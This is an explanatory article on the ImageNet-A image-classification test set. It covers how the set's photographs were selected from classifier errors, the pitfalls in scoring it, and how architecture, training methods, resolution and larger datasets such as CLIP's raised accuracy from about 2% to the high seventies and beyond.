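# How accuracy on ImageNet-A rose, and what the rise says about robustness

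## How ImageNet-A was built and how models are scored on it

ImageNet-A is a test set of 7,500 real, unedited photographs for image classifiers, programs that choose one label for a picture from a fixed list. Every photograph is in the set because a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, labelled it incorrectly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced the set in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, and a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch labelled about 2% of it correctly. By 2022 the best reported model had reached 94%. How much of that rise reflects more robust classifiers depends partly on how the photographs were chosen and partly on how answers are scored.

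The classes come from ImageNet-1K, the standard dataset for this task, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images that serve as the usual test. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-ranked class is correct. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, which processes an image by passing small learned filters across it in successive layers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that the common version scores 76.13% on the validation images.

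That 76% accuracy applies to pictures much like the ones the network trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model trained on and the kind it is tested on, and it usually lowers accuracy. A shift can be synthetic, made by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images, or natural, with unedited images. ImageNet-A is a natural shift, but an unusual one, because researchers chose its images based on a model's mistakes.

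The paper's title uses "adversarial" in an unusual sense. In this field the word usually refers to a perturbation attack, a small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixels that makes a model misclassify it, though a person often can't see the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which most such changes, computed against one model, carried over only to models of the same family. A natural adversarial example is a photograph with no computed change, of a dragonfly for instance, that the researchers kept because a classifier got it wrong. These failures do carry over between families. DenseNet-121, a network of a different design that played no part in the selection, scores around 2% on ImageNet-A.

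### Choosing the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues first cut the 1,000 classes down to 200, so that any error among those left would be glaring, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than forgivable, like confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes whose appearance had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), classes that tend to be the background of a photograph ("valley") and classes that appear together, such as honeycomb, bee, bee house and bee eater. Of those four, only "bee" is in the final list, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues print in full in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts 77 organisms, 104 artifacts and 19 others among the 200 classes.

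They then downloaded many pictures for each class, relying on user-supplied labels and tags. The animal pictures came largely from iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife, and the object pictures from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, among other places. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use instead, because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images.

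The researchers filtered the pictures with two ResNet-50s. One was trained on ImageNet-1K and then trained further on only the 200 classes. The other was an ordinary 1,000-class network, from which they used only the 200 relevant outputs. Each network classified ten crops of every picture (the four corners and the centre, plus the mirror image of each). The researchers removed a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, so the remaining pictures are not near misses. This is an unusually strict form of adversarial filtering, which means building a test set by keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that similar filters for language datasets had removed only the easiest examples, whereas theirs also removed all those of medium difficulty.

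Certain mistakes, such as confusions between Persian cats and lynxes, dominated the remaining images, so a second round capped each type of confusion at 15 images. Over several months, graduate students then picked the final photographs by hand from this shortlist, looking for clear, good-quality pictures that showed only one class. They had memorised the class list so that they would notice an object from a second class.

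For the dragonfly class, the researchers downloaded 81,413 images from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two ResNet-50s removed about nine in ten, leaving 8,925. The cap of 15 images per wrong label cut those to 1,452, which must therefore span at least 97 different wrong labels. The students chose 80 of these, roughly one in a thousand of the original download, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that hundreds more would have qualified had there been time.

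A classifier also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, so a filter for hard images also selects images with bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied ImageNet-A's filtering rule to the 10,000 ImageNet validation images of the same 200 classes, where later human relabelling shows which labels are wrong. Of the images that passed the filter, 24.1% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the validation set as a whole. The released ImageNet-A seems to have a lower error rate than the filtered images. One annotator, who could not see the official labels, estimated that 10% of its labels are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. Hand selection probably explains much of the difference, but the experiment cannot prove this because the two sets of images came from different sources.

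### What the classifiers got wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described the kinds of failure they kept seeing. One kind was applying a label too broadly. A network may label metal in general as "sundial", and thin radiating lines are enough for it to predict "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Networks also applied "tricycle" to bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators.

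Other failures came from relying on colour and texture, as in some of the dragonfly pictures. In one example in the supplement, a classifier labels a picture "banana" with high confidence, but classifies it correctly once the colours are changed.

Classifiers can also learn to identify an object by its usual background, because ImageNet training attaches one label to the whole picture. The researchers found that classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Predictions could be erratic as well. For different pictures of a swimming alligator, they included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

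These observations were made by eye, supported by heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. They give a fair idea of what is in the set, but they don't include a count of how many of the 7,500 images mislead models through background and how many through texture. A rise in the overall score also doesn't show which of these mistakes a newer model has stopped making.

### The reference points, and ResNet-50's two scores

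Random guessing among ImageNet-A's 200 classes gives an accuracy of 0.5%. Standard classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on ImageNet-A itself is about 90%.

The human figure is less certain than it looks. It is an estimate for the researchers' own graduate students, who had memorised the classes to build the set, so most people would probably do worse. It supports the main point that the photographs remain recognisable, but it should not be treated as a ceiling on accuracy. If Guo's 10% is near the truth, even a person who named every object correctly would be marked wrong on about a tenth of the photographs because of bad labels. The human figure may partly reflect those same label errors, though this is a guess.

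The literature reports both 0% and about 2% for ResNet-50, depending on which trained weights were tested. The researchers deleted every image that the filter models classified correctly, so those models' weights, or similar ones, score almost nothing. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the results page of the timm library of image models, lists 0% for a typical ResNet-50. The 2.17% comes from a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch after the filtering. It has the same design and training data but different random starting weights, so some of its errors fall on different images, and it classifies about 163 of the 7,500 correctly.

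Progress is better measured from 2.17% than from 0%, because the 0% applies to one particular set of weights and can produce misleading comparisons. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested several networks the same way, and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, scored 1.75% on ImageNet-A while ResNet-50 scored 0.21%. AlexNet scored higher because it wasn't used to select the images, not because it is more robust. Still, the fresh network recovered only about two of the roughly 90 points that separate ImageNet-A from ordinary images, so most of the difficulty was not specific to the two filter models.

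### Why published scores can be hard to compare

A standard classifier has 1,000 outputs and ImageNet-A has 200 classes, so an evaluator has to decide what to do with the other 800. Hendrycks and colleagues ignore them. Including them can lower a model's accuracy but never raise it, because a correct class that ranks first among all 1,000 also ranks first among the 200. For example, a dragonfly that the model labels a damselfly is wrong when all 1,000 classes are included but may be right when only the 200 are, since "damselfly" is an ImageNet-1K class that ImageNet-A leaves out. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 0.5% with 200 classes and 0.1% with 1,000. Evaluators face the same choice in zero-shot classification, which matches images to written class names without training on labelled examples of the task, because they must supply a list of either 200 names or 1,000.

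The clean ImageNet score used for comparison should also cover only the same 200 classes, as it does on the timm results page, because those classes are easier than the full 1,000. ResNet-50's 2% on ImageNet-A is 74 points below its 76% on all 1,000 classes, but about 88 points below the roughly 90% it would get on the matching 200.

Incorrect label mapping can invalidate a result. ImageNet-A is distributed as 200 class folders, which a careless script will number 0 to 199. Those numbers do not match the positions of the same classes among a model's 1,000 outputs. Unless the evaluator converts between the two, nearly every correct answer counts as an error, and a good model scores close to zero. This bug is easy to miss because such a low score is plausible on ImageNet-A, though it would look wrong on most test sets.

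Image size can greatly affect a model's score. The standard preparation resizes a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a 224-by-224 square from the middle. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the ImageNet-A pictures further before cropping them. This alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, without retraining.

Two things seem to explain this. The filter guaranteed failure only at the framings it tried, so even the model used for filtering can succeed at a new one. The set also has a strong centre bias. Taesiri and colleagues let ResNet-50 try several zoom levels at each of nine positions and gave credit if any of them worked. The worst off-centre position scored about 25 points below the centre, whereas the gap was small on ordinary ImageNet. Zooming into the middle therefore tends to enlarge the object and remove distractions. Newer models often take inputs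 larger than 224 pixels, so when a paper compares one with an older model at the standard size, some of the difference may come from the framing rather than the model. The fourteen-point effect of framing is larger than many published improvements on this test.

### Effective robustness

Even with identical scoring, a higher score on shifted data doesn't necessarily mean a model is more robust, because a better classifier tends to do better on every test. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point ahead on the shifted test because it started ten points higher, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

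Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁(f) is its accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β takes a standard accuracy and returns the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. The result, ρ(f), is positive when the model's shifted accuracy is higher than expected and zero when it equals the expected value. For ImageNet-A, acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes.

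Effective robustness depends on β, which Taori and colleagues estimate from data. They use only the standard models in their collection (78 of 204), meaning those trained on ImageNet-1K with no special measures for robustness, and plot shifted accuracy against standard accuracy. Both axes use the logit scale, on which an accuracy a becomes ln(a/(1 − a)), so the step from 90% to 95% is almost four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. β is a straight line through those points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line predicts 68% shifted accuracy for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 80% for one with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4, which reverses their ranking by raw score.

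A positive ρ is not enough to recommend a training method, because a method can raise ρ while lowering the model's accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test when the method is applied to a given model, and they want both measures to be positive. On ImageNet-A, the filtering bends the curve β at ResNet-50's accuracy, so they fit one line below that point and another above it.

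## What augmentation, model size and architecture add when the training images stay the same

Using only the ImageNet-1K training images, researchers raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.17% with a plain ResNet-50 to about 62% with better network designs and larger inputs, and to 76.7% with a different way of training. Augmentation, the easiest change to try, contributed the least.

### Augmentation

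Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, so a network seldom trains on exactly the same picture twice. Hendrycks and colleagues compared seven techniques on ResNet-50.

| Technique | What it does during training | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Adds perturbation attacks to the images | 1.68% |
| Stylised images | Replaces textures with those of paintings | 2.30% |
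| AugMix | Blends several altered copies of one image | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random region | 4.4% |
| MoEx | Swaps the mean and spread of internal features between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Averages two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |

CutMix, the most effective augmentation tested, adds about five percentage points to accuracy on ImageNet-A, or some 385 photographs. Adversarial training, which protects against computed perturbations, slightly lowers accuracy. Training on stylised images, which have borrowed textures, adds only 0.13 points, or about ten photographs. This result is more surprising, because Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed classifiers relying on texture, and the same training greatly improves accuracy on images with synthetic corruptions.

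Combining techniques doesn't add their gains together. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-50 scored 3.3%. Mixup plus RandAugment, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes, raised that to 6.3%, but adding CutMix as well lowered it to 5.5%. Longer training may also account for part of what some of these techniques seem to add, since OpenCodePapers, a public leaderboard, lists 4.2% for a ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

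### Size and design in convolutional networks

Going from 18 layers (ResNet-18) to 152 (ResNet-152) increases the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, from about 12 million to 60 million. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 1.15% to 6.05%.

A small change in architecture can raise accuracy as much as adding many layers. Squeeze-and-Excitation adds a side branch to each block of layers. The branch averages each feature channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image, computes a weight for each channel from those averages, and multiplies the channel by its weight. This lets the network strengthen or weaken a feature depending on what else is in the image. ResNet-50 with this addition scores 6.17% on ImageNet-A, slightly more than a plain ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers.

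Res2Net splits the channels within each block into groups and filters them one after another, with each group also receiving the previous group's output. Later groups therefore cover larger areas of the image, so one block can respond to patterns of several sizes. Res2Net-50 reaches 14.6% and Res2Net-152 reaches 22.4%. Among these 50-layer networks, accuracy ranges from about 2% to almost 15%, a much wider spread than depth alone produced.

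### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the image into patches. With a 224-by-224 image and patches 16 pixels square, there are 196 of them. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. Each layer then updates every token using all the others, through an operation called attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

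For each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a reasonable range, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one. Each token's new content is the weighted average of all the values. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. Early convolutional layers combine only neighbouring pixels, whereas attention can relate opposite corners of a picture from the first layer.

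Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K with heavy augmentation. DeiT-small, with 22 million parameters, scored 19.0% on ImageNet-A, and DeiT-base, with 86 million, scored 28.2%. DeiT-small beat Res2Net-50, which is about the same size, by 4.4 points. But DeiT's training included Mixup, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Mixup alone had given ResNets about four points, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DeiT-small's lead came from its architecture and how much from its training.

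### Transformers and convolutional networks under matched training

Bai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-small, which is a transformer, for 100 epochs each. The two had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, at 76.9% and 76.8%, but on ImageNet-A the ResNet scored 3.2% and the transformer 12.2%. Giving the ResNet the transformer's full recipe raised its ImageNet-A score to 4.5%, and choosing the best settings for it raised the score to 6.3%. Training settings therefore account for about a third of the nine-point gap.

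A larger ResNet closes more of the gap with DeiT on ImageNet-A. After 300 epochs, DeiT-small scored 19.2%, while ResNet-101, which has twice the parameters and about the same standard accuracy, scored 17.6%. DeiT-base and ResNet-200, which also have similar standard accuracy, scored 27.9% and 23.8%. ResNets may also be at a disadvantage on this test because its images were filtered using ResNet-50s.

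In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) concluded the opposite, that convolutional networks are more robust to natural shifts. They trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs with only light augmentation. ViT-B/16, a plain transformer the size of DeiT-base, scored 3.9% on ImageNet-A, not far above ResNet-50's 2.1%. But plain transformers overfit without heavy augmentation, and this one reached only 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet, almost ten points below ResNet-50. With a training recipe meant for transformers, it scored 75.1% on ordinary ImageNet and 6.5% on ImageNet-A. Even under the light recipe, the top model on ImageNet-A was Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The disagreement seems to come mostly from different views of what counts as a fair recipe.

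Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, gave convolutional networks features of transformers by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and removing some of the layers that rescale or threshold the signal. Trained with the same 300-epoch recipe, the redesigned networks beat DeiT-small on four other robustness tests, including sketches and corrupted images. On ImageNet-A they scored lower, between 11.8% and 14.0% against DeiT-small's 19.9%. With inputs of 320 pixels instead of 224, the best of them scored 22.3% and DeiT-small scored 23.6%.

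The cleanest test of architecture is in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022), which compares two networks with the same layout and almost the same size, about 100 million parameters. ConvFormer-B36 uses convolutions throughout, while CAFormer-B36 uses attention in the last two of its four stages. At 224 pixels, ConvFormer scores 40.1% on ImageNet-A and CAFormer 48.5%, although only 0.7 points separate them on ordinary images. The ImageNet-A gap is close to eight points at all four model sizes tested, and neither network is a ResNet. The two were trained with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters, but this seems unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

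Attention still improves accuracy on ImageNet-A when training is matched, but by less than the early comparisons suggested, and not in every transformer. *TransNeXt* (Shi, 2023) collected scores for models of about 88 million parameters, in which the convolutional ConvNeXt-B reaches 36.7% and the transformer Swin-B 35.9%.

### Models of the same size

Models with similar parameter counts get noticeably different scores, so size alone doesn't explain the gains. The models below were all trained only on ImageNet-1K and take 224-pixel inputs. Shi reports the figures.

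| Model | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 22.1 | 79.9% | 19.8% |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 81.2% | 21.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 82.1% | 24.2% |
| PVTv2-B2 | 25.4 | 82.0% | 27.9% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 30.9 | 83.4% | 32.8% |
| BiFormer-S | 25.5 | 83.8% | 39.5% |
| TransNeXt-Tiny | 28.2 | 84.0% | 39.9% |

ImageNet-A accuracy doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while model size hardly changes and standard accuracy rises by four points. TransNeXt-Tiny beats ConvNeXt-B, which has three times as many parameters. Different teams developed these models, so some of the spread may come from their training recipes.

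Shi also rebuilt an older transformer into the smallest TransNeXt step by step, which better isolates the effect of design. The parameter count stayed between 12.8 and 14.9 million, while ImageNet-A accuracy rose from 8.2% to 29.9%. No single change accounts for most of the rise. A deeper, thinner network added 5.0 points. A new form of attention, in which each position uses fine detail from its immediate neighbours and a coarse summary of the whole image, added 3.4. Letting the model learn how the relative positions of those neighbours should affect their attention weights added another 4.1. The final change raised standard accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered ImageNet-A accuracy by 1.1.

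Larger models of the same design still score higher. TransNeXt goes from 29.9% with 12.8 million parameters to 50.6% with 89.7 million. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network several times larger than the larger TransNeXt, scored 49.6% without extra training images.

### Input resolution

Yu and colleagues trained CAFormer-B36 at 224 pixels, then for 30 more epochs at 384. The extra training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 48.5% to 61.9%, but on ordinary images only from 85.5% to 86.4%. All eight of their ImageNet-1K models gained between 13 and 17 points on ImageNet-A from the same step. TransNeXt-Base improved similarly, from 50.6% to 61.6%, after only five extra epochs. CAFormer-B36 had scored slightly higher a year earlier, although Shi presents TransNeXt-Base's result as a new best for supervised ImageNet-1K models.

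The extra epochs confound the comparison slightly, but they probably aren't the main cause of the gain on ImageNet-A, because CAFormer-B36 barely changed on other shifted tests. Its accuracy on sketches stayed at 42.5%, its error on corrupted images went from 42.6 to 42.8, and its accuracy on artistic renditions of objects rose by about one point. Larger inputs seem to fix a problem particular to ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues conjecture that its objects tend to be smaller than those in ordinary ImageNet pictures, which would fit Taesiri and colleagues' large gains from zooming in.

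A higher input resolution can also make up for a smaller model. CAFormer-S18, with 26 million parameters, scores 48.9% at 384 pixels, about the same as the 99-million-parameter CAFormer-B36 at 224, and needs less computation per image. The 62% scores include a gain of more than ten points from the larger input. At 224 pixels, the best of these supervised designs score about 50%.

### Learning from the same images without labels

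The largest gain came from changing the training task. *Masked autoencoders* (MAE) hide three-quarters of an image's patches and train a transformer to reconstruct the missing pixels, which requires no labels. The model then trains on the usual labelled task. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) compares this method with ordinary supervised training on the same ImageNet-1K images, for three sizes of plain vision transformer.

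| Parameters (millions) | Supervised from the start | MAE first |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 27.2% | 35.9% |
| 304 | 29.6% | 57.1% |
| 632 | 33.1% | 68.2% |

A sevenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by about six points under supervised training and by 32 points after MAE pre-training. A likely reason is that large transformers overfit when they learn only from 1.28 million labels, whereas reconstructing pixels gives them much more to learn from each image. The benefit of size depends heavily on the training method, so larger models that do no better under one method may still do better under another.

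Other label-free methods also help, including DINO and MoCo-v3, which train a model to produce matching outputs for different versions of the same picture. *MultiMAE* (2022) reports that the 86-million-parameter transformer scored 24.2% with supervised training, 35.1% with MAE, 35.5% with DINO and 33.2% with MoCo-v3.

The largest MAE model reached 76.7% at 448 pixels, the highest score OpenCodePapers lists for a model trained only on ImageNet-1K images, though the newest entry on its ImageNet-A leaderboard dates from January 2024.

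## What larger and more varied training data add

The highest ImageNet-A scores come from models trained on far more than ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million images. But the first attempts to add data helped little, and researchers still disagree about why later ones helped so much.

### Giving a ResNet-50 more data

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed only its training images. They relied mostly on pretraining, which means training a model on a large general dataset before training it further for a particular task (fine-tuning).

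Their first dataset, Places365, consists of photographs labelled by type of scene. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained on it develop more object detectors and fewer texture detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, so they might make different mistakes. But after pretraining on Places365 and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the network scored 1.56%, slightly below the 2.17% of the ResNet-50 without pretraining.

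The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on 6,000 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs and tested it on the other 1,500. Accuracy stayed below 2%, and the correct class was among the network's top five predictions less than 5% of the time. The photographs seem to be hard for many different reasons, since if they shared a simple quirk, 6,000 examples would probably have been enough for the network to learn it.

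Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, helped more, raising accuracy to 11.41%. That gain of nine points required ten times the data, whereas replacing ResNet-50's blocks with Res2Net's had added twelve points with no new images. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were the more promising route. Their results supported this, but they had tested extra data only on a fairly small network.

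### Instagram photographs and Noisy Student

Much larger models trained on much larger datasets did far better. A ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, scored 61.0% after pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images labeled with users' tags. Versions trained only on ImageNet-1K scored 5.9% and 7.3%. The extra data doesn't explain the whole gain, because the Instagram model also has 829 million parameters, about ten times as many as a standard ResNeXt-101.

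Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, reached 83.7% without using any new human labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a "teacher" on the labelled ImageNet-1K images. The first teacher was EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network with 66 million parameters.
2. Use the teacher to label other images. These came from JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million images, whose existing labels the researchers ignored. Each new label, or pseudo-label, is a list of probabilities for the 1,000 classes. The researchers dropped images that a small classifier was unsure about and balanced the classes, which left 81 million different images.
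3. Train a "student" of the same size or larger on both sets of images, while adding noise. The noise consists of random edits to the pictures, randomly switched-off features and randomly skipped layers.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat. Xie and colleagues did three rounds with EfficientNet-L2, a network of 480 million parameters, as the student.

The student minimises the sum of two average losses:

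(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ ℓ(ỹⱼ, f(x̃ⱼ))

The first average covers the n labelled images xᵢ and their labels yᵢ, and the second covers the m other images x̃ⱼ and their pseudo-labels ỹⱼ. The function f gives the student's prediction under noise, and ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Because of the noise, the student has to match the teacher's prediction for a clean image while processing a distorted version of it. Without noise, a student that copied its teacher would have nothing more to learn from the second term.

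EfficientNet-L2 scores 49.6% on ImageNet-A without this procedure and 83.7% with it. The procedure raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet only from 85.5% to 88.4%. Both versions used the same architecture and RandAugment, so neither explains the 34-point gain. But the procedure also added successive teachers and much more computation. In the last round, the student processed 28 pseudo-labelled images for every labelled one.

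Xie and colleagues didn't measure the effect of each ingredient on ImageNet-A. On ordinary ImageNet, the number of extra images made little difference to a smaller EfficientNet, which scored 84.0% with the full set and 83.9% with a sixteenth of it, although the researchers note that larger models may benefit from more. Noisy Student added only 1.3 points to a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet, which fits the suspicion that Hendrycks and colleagues had tested extra data on too small a network.

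The gain did not extend to a strong perturbation attack, under which Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy only from 1.1% to 4.4%.

Extra training data doesn't reliably improve robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues compared models more accurate than ResNet-50 and found that most of those with clearly positive effective robustness had trained on much more data, but other models trained on more data showed no such benefit.

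### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, learns from images paired with text instead of class labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million such pairs from the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second does the same for each text. At each training step, the model is trained to match the images and texts in a batch of 32,768 pairs. This training is called contrastive because it pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

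The same ability gives a classifier without further training. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dragonfly", and CLIP computes the probability that image x belongs to class k:

p(k | x) = exp(s(x, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, tⱼ)/τ)

Here tₖ is the text for class k, s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (how closely they point in the same direction), and τ is a learned number that controls how much weight the best match gets. The sum runs over all the classes. The wording of the texts matters, partly because some class names are ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. On ordinary ImageNet, using the template "A photo of a …" instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

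The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1% and the ResNet-101 scored 2.7%. CLIP also led by 51 points on artistic renditions, 40 on objects in unusual positions and settings, 35 on sketches, and 6 on ImageNet-V2, a close replica of the original test. The ImageNet-A gap is the largest, but comparing CLIP with a ResNet-101 inflates it more than the others, because ImageNet-A's filter removed the images that two close relatives of ResNet-101 could classify.

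The gap looks much smaller when CLIP is compared with the largest MAE model, which used only ImageNet-1K images and reached 76.7% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as CLIP. The two models are not matched, because MAE was a bigger network with larger inputs and had trained on ImageNet's labels. Still, its result shows that a model can score in the high seventies without 400 million captions.

Radford and colleagues also adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They left its image network unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 1.9 points. Among the other test sets, accuracy fell on renditions, sketches and unusually placed objects, and rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2. The researchers said they could not confidently explain the results.

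The adapted model still scores about 75% on ImageNet-A, so most of CLIP's advantage over the ResNet-101 must come from its image embeddings, and very little from the zero-shot method of choosing a class.

### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, language in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

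To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against standard accuracy, both models fell on roughly the same line, so language had added no effective robustness.

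A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had learned from the images alone, using the 11% of them whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The model had no language component, yet it scored 35.7% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and had similar effective robustness.

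The other possible explanations did no better. More than a hundred variations of the prompts gave no real benefit, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet images. MAE was a partial exception, since it gave more effective robustness than the contrastive methods, though still much less than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues could not say why. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which is evidence against size alone. The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training data.

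The evidence is good, but little of it concerns ImageNet-A. Fang and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their main averages because its filtering distorts the usual linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other test sets. For the caption experiment, they separately report ImageNet-A scores of 3.0% for the model trained on text and 3.8% for the one trained on labels. Both scores are too close to zero for us to infer much about models that score 77%.

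*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on ImageNet-A, listing scores for the same small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on different data.

| Training data | Images (millions) | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set | 400 | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| LAION-400M, a public set | 413 | 62.9% | 21.6% |
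| LAION-400M without near-repeats | 200 | 62.1% | 21.7% |
| The same, plus ImageNet-1K | 201 | 68.7% | 23.3% |

Halving the LAION training set didn't change the ImageNet-A score, but switching between two training sets of about the same size changed it by ten points. This supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the kind of images matters more than the number. The LAION model was seven points ahead on sketches, however, so the ImageNet-A result doesn't show that OpenAI's data are better in general.

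The table also shows how much accuracy depends on the model. OpenAI's data gave 31.4% with this small network and 77.1% with the best CLIP model, which is larger, cuts the image into finer patches and takes 336-pixel inputs. More than half of the best model's score therefore depends on the network rather than the dataset, although a larger network presumably also needs the data to make use of its size.

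### Did the models see the test images in training?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so a training set of hundreds of millions of web images may contain copies of them or very similar pictures. Radford and colleagues considered direct overlap with CLIP's training data unlikely.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the broader worry about similar pictures by removing them from the training data and training again. For each test photograph, they used CLIP embeddings to find the most similar image in the ImageNet-1K training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the photograph than that image was. The remaining LAION images were therefore no closer to each test photograph than the closest ImageNet training image.

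For ImageNet-A, this meant deleting only 138,852 of about 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 23.33% to 22.99%, a difference of about 25 photographs. For sketches, it meant deleting 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. LAION evidently contains many close matches for the sketches, but it is no closer to ImageNet-A than ImageNet-1K is.

This is strong evidence that near-copies don't explain this model's ImageNet-A score. It is weaker evidence about the models that score 80% or 90%, because a larger network could memorise more. The experiment also kept web images that were no more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. The LAION model's accuracy was still strongly correlated with how similar a test image was to its nearest training image.

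### A different yardstick for effective robustness

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, question whether CLIP-style models have extra robustness at all. (This Shi is not the designer of TransNeXt.) The usual baseline is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, whose images match the training data of a classifier trained on ImageNet but not that of a model trained on web images. The web-trained model may therefore do relatively badly on ImageNet, which lowers the accuracy expected of it on shifted data and makes its actual accuracy look impressive.

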